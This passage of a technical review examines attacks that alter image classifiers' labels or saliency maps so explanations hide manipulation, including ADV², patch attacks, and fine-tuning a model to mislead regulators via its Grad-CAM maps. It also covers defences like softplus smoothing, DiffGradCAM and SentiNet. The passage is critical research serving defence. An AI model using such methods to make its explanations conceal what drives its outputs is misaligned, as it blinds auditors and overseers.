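They also tried a perturbation of up to 8/255 over the whole image, and judged it using the true-class map. On 5,000 ImageNet images, drawing a box around the hot part of the map gave the wrong location for 66.7% of the original images, 67.7% after ordinary PGD and 76.0% after their attack. Ordinary PGD therefore hardly changed how often the map located the object, which bears on the distraction hypothesis. But the maps were already poor at locating objects in the original images, which leaves less room to see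 a change. It is also unclear what loss their attack optimised here. They say they extended the mask to the whole image, but with a map that sums to 1, that would make the extra term constant, so they must have used a different loss.

### Does a dark patch prove the map wrong?

Subramanya and colleagues conclude from the patch results that Grad-CAM doesn't reliably show the cause of the wrong label. They argue that the cause must lie inside the patch, which Grad-CAM doesn't highlight.

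One could reply that a patch may alter how the network responds to the rest of the picture, or how much those responses count. The network would then be using evidence from outside the patch, and a map that leaves the patch dark would be accurate.

The formula for class activation mapping (CAM), the forerunner of Grad-CAM, helps to test this reply. CAM applies to networks that average their last feature maps and then use a linear output layer, as ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 do. Zhang and colleagues write the score of class $c$ as

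$$z_c = \sum_{i,j} m_c[i,j], \qquad m_c[i,j] = \sum_k w_{k,c}\, a_k[i,j],$$

where $a_k[i,j]$ is the response of feature map $k$ at position $(i,j)$ and $w_{k,c}$ is the fixed weight that connects it to class $c$. Up to a constant, the score is the total of the CAM map. If the target score is high and the map is dark at the patch, the evidence in the last layer must be somewhere else.

Suppose the target map has these totals:

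| | Cells under the patch | All other cells | Target score | Energy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Ordinary patch | 8 | 2 | 10 | 80% |
| Hidden patch | 0.5 | 9.5 | 10 | 5% |

Either patch raises the score by 9, and restoring the original pixels would bring it back to 1. But with the hidden patch, 8.5 of the 9 points come from cells outside the patch. This is possible because a cell in the last layer receives information from a large part of the image, so pixels in one corner can change cells far from it.

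The reply is partly right. In ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, the patch can't change how much a distant cell counts, because the weights are fixed, but it can change what the cell contains. In VGG19, which has several layers between the last feature maps and the label, it can change both. The map may therefore correctly show where the evidence lies in the last layer. The mistake is to stretch it over the photograph and assume that each cell reflects the pixels underneath.

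This doesn't make Grad-CAM suitable for finding tampering. An analyst looking for tampering wants to know which pixels caused the label, and Subramanya and colleagues' argument holds for that question. Their occlusion test supports it, since covering parts of the hidden patch lowered the target score much more than covering an average part of the image. The universal patches worked on photographs the attacker had never seen, so they can't have relied on particular features that happened to be elsewhere in the picture. This counts against one version of the reply, but the patches could still have influenced cells beyond the patch in every image.

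A patch can also change the label by adding evidence against the correct label, without raising the target score. If "bulldog" scores 12 and "soccer ball" 10, a patch that lowers the "bulldog" score by 4 makes "soccer ball" the prediction. The map for "soccer ball" might not change. *DiffGradCAM* criticises maps of a single class score partly for this reason. Lowering the correct label's score is probably not the main explanation for the targeted results, because a target chosen at random from 999 labels usually starts far behind and its score has to rise. It may matter more for untargeted patches.

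Two further tests, neither of which Subramanya and colleagues report, would help to separate these possibilities. Pasting the hidden patch onto a plain grey image would show whether the patch works without the rest of the picture. Restoring the clean values of the last-layer cells outside the patch, as in activation patching, would measure how much of the effect passes through those cells.

### A chosen label and a chosen map

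Hiding a patch only requires the map to be dark in one place. ADV², the attack introduced by Zhang and colleagues, asks for more, because the attacker picks a complete map for the altered image to produce. The perturbation may cover the whole image but is limited to about 8 brightness levels. With $f$ for the classifier, $g$ for the method that draws the map (the interpreter), $c_t$ for the target label and $m_t$ for the target map, the attacker solves

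$$\min_x \; \ell_{\text{prd}}(f(x), c_t) + \lambda \,\|g(x; f) - m_t\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

The loss $\ell_{\text{prd}}$ is small when the classifier gives the target label, and the other term is small when the saliency map matches the target map. The target is usually the map of the original image $x_0$, so that a person who checks the explanation sees nothing unusual. Using this target makes most sense when the person can't judge the label by eye, because they wouldn't need a saliency map to notice that a photograph of a dog labelled "airliner" is misclassified.

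Zhang and colleagues begin with several hundred steps of ordinary PGD, which quickly finds an image that the classifier mislabels, and then switch to the joint loss. This method works directly only if the attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the map. They had to add something to it for three of the four interpreters they attacked.

**GRAD** uses the input gradient as its map, so an attacker who wants to change the map needs to know how the gradient responds to the pixels. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, and the gradient is constant within each piece, so this calculation gives the attacker hardly any direction to follow. Zhang and colleagues replaced the ReLU's abrupt change of slope with a smooth curve during backpropagation. They also kept the attack from pushing the target label's probability all the way to 1, where the gradient vanishes.

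**CAM** needed no special treatment because its map is a weighted sum of feature maps, which gradients pass through easily. The same procedure worked on Grad-CAM.

**RTS** uses a second network, trained in advance, to produce the map in one pass. Attacking only the finished map often failed, because the part of this network that extracts features strongly influences the map. The attack therefore adds a loss term that pulls those features towards the ones associated with the target label.

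**MASK** runs a new optimisation for every image to find a small region that, when replaced by noise, sharply lowers the probability of the predicted label. The attacker therefore has no simple formula for the map to differentiate, and instead alternates between improving an estimate of the mask and adjusting the image, taking into account how each adjustment will change the mask. About every 50 rounds, the attacker replaces the estimate with the result of a full run of MASK, because it would otherwise drift away from the true map.

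### How closely the maps matched

Zhang and colleagues attacked 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images for each of two networks, choosing the target labels at random. ADV² succeeded on at least 98% of images on ResNet-50 and at least 96% on DenseNet-169, close to the 100% that ordinary PGD achieved.

They also attacked a skin-cancer classifier, a ResNet-based network that came second in a 2018 competition to sort images of skin lesions into seven diseases. The table gives the average difference per pixel between the saliency maps of the original and altered images, on a scale from 0 to 1.

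| Interpreter | ImageNet, PGD | ImageNet, ADV² | Skin lesions, PGD | Skin lesions, ADV² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAD | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| CAM | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| MASK | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| RTS | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

These maps are for the predicted class, so part of the change under PGD may come from the switch to another class. But a person checking the system would see this same comparison, and ADV² removes most of the difference.

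Zhang and colleagues also measured the overlap between the highlighted regions of the original and altered maps, on a scale where 1 means identical regions. For every interpreter, it exceeded 0.5 on ImageNet and 0.62 on the skin lesions. The threshold of 0.5 for a plausible map comes from object detection, where it is used to judge whether a box has found an object, and it may be too low here. Two regions of equal size have an overlap of 0.5 when they share two thirds of their area, and a careful viewer could notice that the other third differs. Zhang and colleagues say that the skin-lesion maps look the same as the originals, but they report no test with dermatologists.

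### The prediction-interpretation gap

A map could stay the same because the altered image still contains the same lesion or the same dog, and a network might use the same region to reach a different label. To test whether labels and maps are more loosely connected than this, Zhang and colleagues chose target maps unrelated to the picture. Each was a rectangle or circle of random size, angle and position.

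On ResNet-50, the attack still produced the target label on at least 99% of images. With CAM, the map differed from the random shape by 0.04 per pixel and from the original map by 0.50. GRAD maps were much harder to steer, differing from the random shape by 0.10 and from the original map by 0.16. Another test took the target map from a photograph of a different class, so that an image could have the label of one class and the map of another. In that test, the attack produced the target label every time.

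An attacker can control both the label and the saliency map because the map only partly explains the classifier's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues call this the prediction-interpretation gap. They suspect the gap exists because each interpreter captures one aspect of the network. GRAD uses gradients, CAM uses the last feature maps, and MASK uses changes in the output when part of the input is removed. An altered image therefore only has to resemble the original in that aspect to produce a similar map.

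The random shapes are good evidence that an attacker can set the map almost at will. They are weaker evidence that the map is wrong than a patch is, because when the whole image is perturbed, there is no known correct map to compare against. In principle, the attack might have made the network use the random rectangle, though it is hard to believe that a rectangle drawn at random is the part of a photograph that best explains the label when the attacker has altered pixels everywhere. For CAM, the network does use the rectangle in a limited sense. The class score is the sum of the map, so if the map matches the rectangle, the last layer's evidence for the target label lies there.

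If each interpreter captures a different aspect of the classifier's behavior, an image built to fool one should not fool the others. Zhang and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50. In the table below, each column is a set of attacked images, and each row gives the change in one interpreter's maps of those images.

| Map drawn by | Ordinary PGD images | Built against GRAD | Built against CAM | Built against MASK | Built against RTS |
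|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAD | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| MASK | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| RTS | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.01 |

They conclude that transfer is low, and none of the images hid the attack from another interpreter nearly as well as from the one they were built against. Images built against MASK changed the RTS map even more than ordinary PGD images did (0.74 against 0.22). But in half of the twelve pairings, the map changed less than under PGD. Images built against CAM transferred best, reducing the change from 0.28 to 0.18 on MASK and from 0.22 to 0.13 on RTS. Similarly, Subramanya and colleagues found that patches built against Grad-CAM were partly hidden from occlusion, which, like MASK, removes pieces of the image. Both papers found partial transfer, though they describe it in opposite terms.

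Because attacks transfer poorly from one saliency map to another, a defender might compare several maps, but an attacker who knows this could add all of them to the loss. A defence based on another kind of explanation has the same weakness. *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) proposes masking the parts of an image linked to the concepts that most influence the prediction, but acknowledges that a patch designed against this defence might manipulate those concepts.

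### Without access, and on transformers

ADV² assumes that the attacker can read both the classifier and the interpreter. Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2022) write in *Towards Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* that all previous attacks on such pairs needed this access, and that theirs was the first attempt without it. *Unveiling Vulnerabilities in Interpretable Deep Learning Systems with Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* describes a later attack that requires no prior knowledge of the classifier or the interpreter. It combines images that transfer from other models with a genetic algorithm, which submits altered images to the target, then keeps and recombines those that score best.

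*Breaking the Illusion of Security via Interpretation* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to vision transformers. Its attack, AdViT, again combines a loss for the wrong label with one that keeps the map close to the original. To get more information out of the transformer, AdViT connects the final classification layer to every block of layers, instead of only the last, and calculates class scores at each stage without any retraining. For a black-box target, the attacker builds the images on a surrogate and improves them with a genetic algorithm.

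They tested AdViT with two interpreters designed for transformers. One combines relevance propagation with gradients and the attention weights of every layer. The other, IA-RED², uses small networks inside the transformer to score how informative each image patch is, and drops patches that score below a threshold, such as 0.5, from the later layers. The IA-RED² map therefore affects the computation as well as describing it, so one might expect the two to be harder to separate.

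Abdukhamidov and colleagues report that AdViT changed the label on 100% of images, both with and without access to the target network. The network's confidence in the wrong label reached 98% with access and 76% without. They also report that the attack consistently produces "accurate" interpretations, meaning maps close to those of the original images. That closeness is a poor measure of accuracy once the label has changed. If the maps barely changed when the prediction went from right to wrong, they leave out something about the prediction.

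### Hidden without a map in the loss

The attacks so far include the saliency map in the loss. *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) describes a patch attack that leaves the map out of the loss but uses Grad-CAM to choose where the patch goes. The attack looks for a square of 84 × 84 pixels, 14% of the image, where the true-class map is bright and the texture is busy. Bright areas should be easier to attack, and people are less likely to notice changes in busy ones. Each pixel's score is in effect its Grad-CAM value multiplied by a measure of local contrast. The attack would therefore choose a rough area with a Grad-CAM value of 0.4 and a contrast of 0.3, which scores 0.12, over a smooth area with values of 0.8 and 0.1, which scores 0.08.

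The attack then starts from the original pixels and lowers the loss

$$w_1\, \ell_{ce}(\hat{x}, y_{\text{target}}) - w_2\, \ell_{ce}(\hat{x}, y) + w_3\, D(x, \hat{x}).$$

Two of the terms make the target label more probable and the correct label $y$ less probable. The third, $D$, penalises visible changes, more heavily in smooth areas. Each update also changes a pixel's red, green and blue values by the same amount, to keep its colour roughly constant. The loss does not use a saliency map.

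On 1,000 ImageNet images, IAP changed the label to "toaster" at least 99% of the time on each of four networks. In a study, 28 people with a background in machine learning picked out the attacked image in 4.2% of pairs, compared with 94.5% for a patch made with PGD under a limit of 16/255.

Dutta and Zhang then checked whether the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map lay inside the patch. It lay outside for 53.7% of attacked images on ResNet-50, about 72% on VGG16, 73% on a small Swin transformer and 81.3% on a larger one. They take this as strong evidence that the attack is stealthy, and as evidence against the view that a patch works by drawing the classifier's attention to itself.

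A point placed at random would land inside the patch 14% of the time. The map's peak fell there more often than that on all four networks, and on ResNet-50 it did so for 46.3% of the images. But IAP places the patch where the map of the original image is already bright, so the peak may have been there before the attack, and the patch didn't necessarily cause it.

The measure also considers only the map's brightest point. If a patch held 40% of the map's heat but the brightest point lay just outside it, this measure would count the patch as hidden, while Subramanya and colleagues' energy ratio would not. Dutta and Zhang also don't state whether they drew the map for "toaster" or for the correct label. A peak on the object would be much less surprising if they drew it for the correct label. For the Swin transformers, the choice of layer and features can also change a Grad-CAM map completely.

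IAP may well be harder to find on a saliency map than an ordinary patch, plausibly because it makes small changes to existing texture. Dutta and Zhang illustrate the difference with an ordinary patch that captures the map's peak, but they don't report how often such patches do so. A fair comparison would measure the energy ratio for "toaster" with IAP and with an ordinary patch in the same square, and would also report the share of the original map that already fell there.

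## Why can a saliency map and a prediction come apart?

ADV² changes an image's label without changing its saliency map, and an explanation-only attack does the reverse. Both are possible because the label depends on the class scores, while many saliency maps depend on how steeply those scores rise or fall as the pixels change. A function can have nearly the same value at two neighbouring points but very different slopes.

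Take a function of one input:

$$f(x) = x + 0.1\sin(100x), \qquad f'(x) = 1 + 10\cos(100x).$$

At $x = 0$ the output is 0 and the gradient is 11. At $x = \pi/100$, about 0.031, the sine is zero again, so the output has risen by only 0.031, but the gradient is now −9. The gradient changes this much because differentiating the ripple, which is 0.1 high, multiplies its height by 100. Neither gradient is close to the output's average rate of increase over longer distances, which is about 1.

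With two pixels, the heat can also move from one to the other:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2 + 0.01\sin(100(x_1 - x_2)).$$

When the pixels are equal, the gradient is (2, 0), so pixel 1 has all the heat. Raising pixel 1 by $\pi/200$ (about 4 brightness levels out of 255) and lowering pixel 2 by the same amount leaves the output exactly the same. But the gradient becomes (0, 2), so all the heat moves to pixel 2.

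### Moving the map on real photographs

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for changes like this in 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, labelled correctly. They used a loop much like PGD, with up to 300 steps and a cap of up to 8 brightness levels, but maximised the change in the map instead of the classification loss. One version of the attack dims the pixels that were brightest in the original map, another moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible from its original position, and a third brightens a chosen region of the map. The attacker looks at the images from all the steps that still get the original label and keeps the one whose map changed most.

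They attacked maps made with the input gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Integrated gradients add up the gradient along a path from a reference image, such as a black one, to the photograph. DeepLIFT, which is related to relevance propagation, measures contributions relative to a reference image. In one example, the attack moved the highlighted area from a trailer truck to a cloud above it on all three maps, but the network still labelled the picture "trailer truck". Integrated gradients were the hardest to manipulate.

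Random noise of 8 levels left less than 30% of the 1,000 brightest pixels in place, on average, for every type of map. The designed attacks changed the maps far more. But 1,000 pixels are only about 2% of the image, and noise mostly reshuffled them without changing the map's overall shape. Ghorbani and colleagues found that movement of the map's centre of mass matched visible changes better than the number of bright pixels left in place, and noise affected this measure much less.

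They explain the fragility partly by the number of pixels. If the score is $S = g(w^\top x)$ for some curved function $g$, a small perturbation $\delta$ changes the gradient at every pixel by the relative amount

$$\frac{w^\top\delta \; g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}.$$

Setting $\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(w)$ makes $w^\top\delta$ grow with the number of pixels, as in the linear account of ordinary adversarial images. But this model is too simple to explain distraction. The perturbation changes the score, and it scales the saliency of every pixel by the same factor, so the map brightens or dims without changing its pattern. In the two-pixel function, raising one pixel and lowering the other moves the map, while raising both increases the output, and these two directions are at right angles. Ghorbani and colleagues show that the direction that moves the map and the direction that changes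 the output can also differ in a two-layer network.

### Curvature and smoothing

An attacker can also choose the whole map. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, minimised

$$\|h(x_{\text{adv}}) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x_{\text{adv}}) - g(x)\|^2,$$

where $h$ is the saliency map, $h^t$ the target map and $g$ the network's output for all classes. The term weighted by $\gamma$ keeps the whole output nearly constant, which is stricter than keeping the top label.

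They ran the attack on VGG-16 with 100 ImageNet images for each of six map types, including the input gradient, integrated gradients and relevance propagation. Each target map came from another photograph chosen at random. The network gave every image the same label as before, the median change in its output was around 0.001, and the new maps closely resembled their targets. In one example, the map showed the words "this explanation was manipulated".

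Their explanation is geometric. All the images with the same score form a surface, and the gradient at each image is perpendicular to it. If a short move along the surface turns the gradient sharply, the surface must be strongly curved. ReLU networks have kinks, where the curvature is infinite. Softplus is a smooth substitute for ReLU:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta x}).$$

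A large $\beta$ gives nearly a ReLU, and a small one gives a gentle bend. For a softplus network whose gradient doesn't get too close to zero, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that two images $p$ and $p_0$ on the same surface satisfy

$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d_g(p, p_0) \le \beta C\, d_g(p, p_0).$$

Here $h$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature, $d_g$ is the distance along the surface, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. Halving $\beta$ halves the upper limit on how far the map can change.

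They therefore propose computing the map on a copy of the network that uses softplus, with $\beta$ around 1, instead of ReLU. The classifier stays the same. This recovered the original maps from manipulated images. When the attacker attacked the smoothed map directly, the resulting map still resembled the target map less than without smoothing.

SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image, has a similar effect. In the one-input function, averaging over noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 changes the two gradients from 11 and −9 to 1.11 and 0.89. SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 copies, while the softplus method needs only one forward and one backward pass.

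The proof covers only gradient maps, although smoothing also helped with the other types in experiments. A smoothed map also describes a slightly different network from the one that made the prediction. As $\beta$ falls, gradient maps look more like those of guided backpropagation, a method whose dependence on the network is in doubt.

### Changed map or changed reasons?

Ghorbani and colleagues object to calling these maps wrong. A gradient map correctly measures how sensitive the network is to tiny changes at one image, both before and after the attack. In the one-input function, 11 and −9 are both correct. On this view, the network is fragile and the map accurately shows this. One could go further and argue that, after the attack, the network reaches the same label for different reasons.

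Their experiment can't rule this out, because it tests only whether the label and the map change. The results from Dombrowski and colleagues make it less plausible, because it is hard to believe that VGG-16 recognises a dog from pixels arranged like a cat, or like a written sentence, while its output stays almost constant. The original map also returned after smoothing, which suggests that the network's behaviour over slightly larger changes was much the same. But neither group reports a direct test, which would remove the pixels that each map highlights and measure how far the score falls.

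### Maps that barely depend on the network

A map that ignored the network would stay the same when the network changed, so stability alone does not make a map trustworthy. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran two tests for this problem. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the maps at each stage. In the second, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the training set, then compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should change greatly in both tests.

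| Map | Result |
|---|---|
| Input gradient | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Failed |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Mixed |

Guided backpropagation computes the input gradient but sets negative values to zero each time it passes back through a ReLU. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by the Grad-CAM map. The maps from both methods stayed practically the same even when all the weights were random. Adebayo and colleagues compare the methods to edge detectors, which outline objects without using a classifier.

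Integrated gradients and gradient × input still showed a recognisable bird after much of the network had been randomised, although the signs of the pixel values had become unrelated to the originals. Both methods multiply gradients by the input. A black pixel with value 0 gets a score of 0 whatever its gradient, so a white digit on a black background will always show up in the map.

Whether Grad-CAM passes the test also depends on the similarity measure. After the weights of Inception v3 were replaced, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as similar to the originals, by SSIM, as those of guided backpropagation did. The studies by Chakraborty and colleagues and by Lorenz and colleagues used SSIM to compare Grad-CAM maps. If SSIM can stay high even when the weights are replaced, a high SSIM is weak evidence that an attack did not change the network's reasoning.

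Guided backpropagation's failure is a serious problem for attack studies that compare maps for different classes. The last layer holds the weights that distinguish one class from another, so if randomising it doesn't change the map, the maps for the true and predicted classes probably look much alike. This may be why Kotyan and Vargas's guided backpropagation maps, unlike their Grad-CAM maps, behaved similarly for both labels. A change in a guided backpropagation map may also come from the altered pixels rather than from how the network processes them.

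Later work partly supports this verdict. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that leaves the backpropagated gradients unmodified responds when the weights are randomized. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the images. Its version of the test used pictures containing several objects and two networks, one trained to name the digit and the other to name the shape. Guided backpropagation and the input gradient both passed because their maps highlighted the object that determined the label.

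Guided backpropagation can show which of two objects a network uses. But most attack studies use photographs with one main object, and a map that outlines that object looks like a good explanation whether or not the network relies on it. Guided backpropagation results from these studies therefore need support from another type of map.

### Training a network to give misleading maps

The person who trains a network can manipulate its saliency maps for every image at once, without altering the images. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, give the example of a developer who wants to hide from a regulator that a model uses race to predict income. They trained existing networks further, using the usual classification loss plus a penalty on the saliency map.

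One penalty pulls the map towards the image's border, another dims the pixels that were originally brightest in the map, and a third moves the map's centre of mass. The table gives the share of 10,000 ImageNet validation images for which the Grad-CAM map counted as fooled, with the network's accuracy on the whole validation set in brackets.

| Manipulation | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
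| None | – (72.4%) | – (76.1%) | – (74.4%) |
| Heat on the frame | 89.2% (71.5%) | 97.3% (74.2%) | 81.8% (73.7%) |
| Brightest pixels dimmed | 96.0% (72.1%) | 99.9% (74.7%) | 98.3% (73.1%) |
| Centre of heat moved | 81.0% (70.6%) | 67.3% (74.7%) | 72.7% (72.4%) |

Heo and colleagues chose the thresholds for success themselves. For the last row, the centre had to move by at least a tenth of the image's diagonal, a fairly modest shift. Still, accuracy fell by at most 2 percentage points, and Grad-CAM was vulnerable even though it had passed the sanity checks.

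They also tried to swap the maps for "African elephant" and "fire truck" on composite pictures containing both. On ResNet50, the Grad-CAM swap succeeded on 76.0% of 200 test images for the elephant and 87.5% for the truck. On DenseNet121, it succeeded on at most 4%.

Continued training might have changed what the network relies on, in which case the new maps could be accurate. Heo and colleagues tested this on a DenseNet121 trained to dim the brightest pixels of its Grad-CAM maps. They disrupted parts of 10,000 images in the order of importance given by each network's maps and measured how much the predictions worsened. When they followed the original network's maps, the predictions of the original and manipulated networks worsened almost identically. When they followed the manipulated network's maps, both networks' predictions worsened less than with a random order. The manipulated network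 was therefore still using much the same regions as the original, while its own maps highlighted others. This rules out the possibility that the new maps were accurate for that network, but they report the test for only one network and one manipulation.

Their explanation of why this works resembles the curvature argument. Two decision boundaries can classify the same images equally well and have very different gradients. SmoothGrad averages gradients over many nearby points, which leaves less freedom to change the map without changing the classifications. VGG19 lost around 10% of its top-five accuracy when its SmoothGrad maps were manipulated convincingly.

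### SHAM and DiffGradCAM

In 2025, *DiffGradCAM* introduced a more realistic misleading map, the Salience-Hoax Activation Map (SHAM). On DenseNet's 7 × 7 grid, it sets 28 cells around the edge to 1 and the rest to 0. Its entropy, which measures how widely the heat is spread, is $\ln 28 = 3.33$. Genuine maps from some networks trained to match human saliency maps average 3.35, so the hoax is about as spread out as they are.

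DenseNets trained with SHAM to detect fake irises were 97.7% accurate, compared with 97.2% for those trained with human annotations of the important regions. The SHAM-trained networks' Grad-CAM maps highlighted the borders.

The proposed remedy relies on softmax depending only on differences between class scores. Suppose a feature map covers a dog, with values that sum to 4 and a weight of 1 for "dog" and 0 for every other class. Further training adds a feature map along the border, with values that sum to 36 and a weight of 1 for every class. All the scores rise equally, so the probabilities don't change, but 90% of the Grad-CAM map for "dog" is now on the border.

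DiffGradCAM replaces the class score in Grad-CAM with the score minus a summary of the other $C - 1$ scores. The version that uses their mean is

$$\Delta^c = y^c - \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j \neq c} y^j.$$

The border feature now has a weight of 1 − 1 = 0 and disappears, while the dog feature keeps its weight of 1. Other versions subtract the highest rival score or a smooth approximation to it.

The paper tested the remedy by fine-tuning four ImageNet networks with SHAM for one epoch (one pass through the training data). It then measured the mean squared difference between each network's maps before and after fine-tuning on 5,000 images. Lower values mean the manipulation changed the map less. Grad-CAM++ is an older variant of Grad-CAM that weights each position separately.

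| Map | DenseNet | ResNet | Inception | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.102 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.111 |
| DiffGradCAM, mean | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.115 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.030 | 0.063 | 0.035 | 0.148 |
| DiffGradCAM++, mean | 0.028 | 0.052 | 0.036 | 0.144 |

Subtracting the mean makes Grad-CAM much more resistant to SHAM on three of the networks but doesn't help on ConvNeXt. On those three, Grad-CAM++ already resists SHAM about as well as Grad-CAM does with the mean subtracted. Subtracting the mean from Grad-CAM++ improves it little.

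Grad-CAM doesn't compare the two leading classes, and the mean version does little to fix this. With 1,000 classes, the closest rival's score has a weight of only 1/999 in the mean. On unmanipulated networks, the maps are almost identical to Grad-CAM's, with a difference below 0.001. Subtracting the highest rival score instead would show the comparison that decides an adversarial image's label, but that version was less resistant to SHAM than the mean version on every network except ConvNeXt.

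The test rewards any map that doesn't change, so a map that ignored the network would get a perfect score. The paper rejects tests that add or remove pixels as unsuitable for this kind of manipulation, but Heo and colleagues used such a test to show that their manipulated maps were wrong. The paper also gives no accuracy for the ImageNet networks after fine-tuning and doesn't try to train a network against DiffGradCAM. A developer who knew which map a regulator would use could put that map in the penalty.

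### An attack without access to the network

The image attacks of 2017 and 2019 required the network's gradients. In November 2025, Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, described one that needs only the network's predictions and saliency maps, along with a supply of images from other classes. It takes a single step:

1. Submit the image and note the class with the second-highest probability.
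2. Choose the image that the network assigns to that class with the most confidence, and get its saliency map.
3. Select a fixed share of the values that count most in favour of that class.
4. Blend those values into the original image at the same positions, with a small weight $\alpha$.

If $\alpha$ is 0.06, a pixel value of 100 blended with one of 200 becomes 0.94 × 100 + 0.06 × 200 = 106. The largest possible change is about 15 levels, almost twice the common limit of 8.

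Pesce and colleagues tested the attack on a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, ViT-B16, with images from 500 ImageNet classes. They measured the change in a saliency map as its total absolute change divided by the original map's total, so two maps with equal totals and no overlap would differ by 200%. The table shows the results for $\alpha = 0.06$ with the top 20% of values, next to those for Gaussian noise. DeepLIFT SHAP averages DeepLIFT over several reference images.

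| Map | ResNet-18, attack | ResNet-18, noise | ViT-B16, attack | ViT-B16, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 68.9% | 58.3% | 84.7% | 49.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 71.5% | 63.0% | 76.8% | 33.1% |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 66.9% | 58.1% | 129.3% | 68.7% |

The attack changed the network's confidence in its original label by 2 to 3.5 percentage points on average, and noise changed it by about 1 point. Pesce and colleagues don't report how often the label changed.

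The attack clearly changes saliency maps more than noise does on the transformer. On ResNet-18 the advantage is small, and noise sometimes changes the maps more when few values are injected. With $\alpha = 0.03$ and the top 1% of values, for example, noise changed integrated gradients by 17.5% and the attack by 14.0%. The measure counts any reshuffling of neighbouring pixels, so a large percentage doesn't necessarily mean that the highlighted area moved elsewhere in the picture. The experiments did not include Grad-CAM, whose coarser maps might react differently.

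The "changed reasons" objection is especially strong here, because the attack inserts features that the network associates with another class. If a photograph of a dog now contains faint traces of a cat, an accurate map should change somewhat. Disrupting the pixels that the old and new maps highlight, as Heo and colleagues did, would help to show whether the new map is misleading or accurately reflects the altered image.

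## Can attention maps be used to detect or resist these attacks?

A defender can check saliency maps for signs of tampering, or train a network so that attacks can't easily disturb its maps. Either defence may do well against attackers who don't know about it, but that is a weak test. An attacker with white-box access can include the map in the attack's loss, as explanation-hiding attacks do. A training method also has to beat ordinary adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial images with their correct labels.

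### Pasting the suspicious region onto other pictures

Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, describe a detector for patches that work on many different images. A patch that turns almost any photograph into a "toaster" should still do so when the detector copies it onto a new photograph, whereas an ordinary part of a picture usually won't change the label. SentiNet works in five steps:

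1. Cut the image into segments and classify each one. Keep the two most confident labels that differ from the prediction for the whole image.
2. Compute the Grad-CAM map for the predicted label and keep every area with at least 15% of the map's maximum. Make further versions of this mask by removing the areas that also light up for the other labels, so that a mask covers the patch but not the object.
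3. Paste the masked region onto 100 clean images and count how many get the suspicious label.
4. Replace the contents of the region with random noise, paste it again, and record the network's average confidence.
5. Compare the two numbers with those for clean images and flag the image if they are unusual.

The noise test is needed because a large region can change a label just by covering the object. Suppose adding a patch makes the classifier label 90 of 100 images "toaster", and replacing the patch with noise leaves the average confidence at 0.9. Adding a large piece of a dog photograph might also change 90 labels to "dog", but noise of the same shape would hide most of each image and could lower the confidence to 0.2. Only the patch combines many changed labels with high confidence under noise.

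Grad-CAM only locates a candidate region here. The decision about whether it is an attack comes from an experiment on the network, so the map doesn't have to be a faithful explanation as long as the mask covers the patch. Removing areas shared with other labels is a crude version of the comparison between classes that DiffGradCAM later built into the map.

Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on patches, trojaned networks and backdoored networks. A trojaned network's weights have been altered to respond to a trigger, while a backdoored network has learned its trigger from poisoned training data. The table counts only attacks that fooled the network, and the digital tests used random noise in step 4.

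| Attack | Attacked images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trojan trigger, face recognition | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Backdoor, road signs | 85.0% | 13.1% |
| Patch, ImageNet | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| Two patches, ImageNet | 99.2% | 4.8% |
| Printed patch, filmed next to a banana | 93.7% | 9.8% |

The detection rates are high, but the false alarms would matter in practice. If one image in 1,000 carried a patch, a false-alarm rate of 4.8% would produce about 48 false alarms for every real patch. The filmed test has 1,151 frames, but they all show the same banana, so they are weak evidence of how well detection works in other scenes. SentiNet also took about 2.5 seconds per image, which is too slow for driving.

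### Attackers who know about SentiNet

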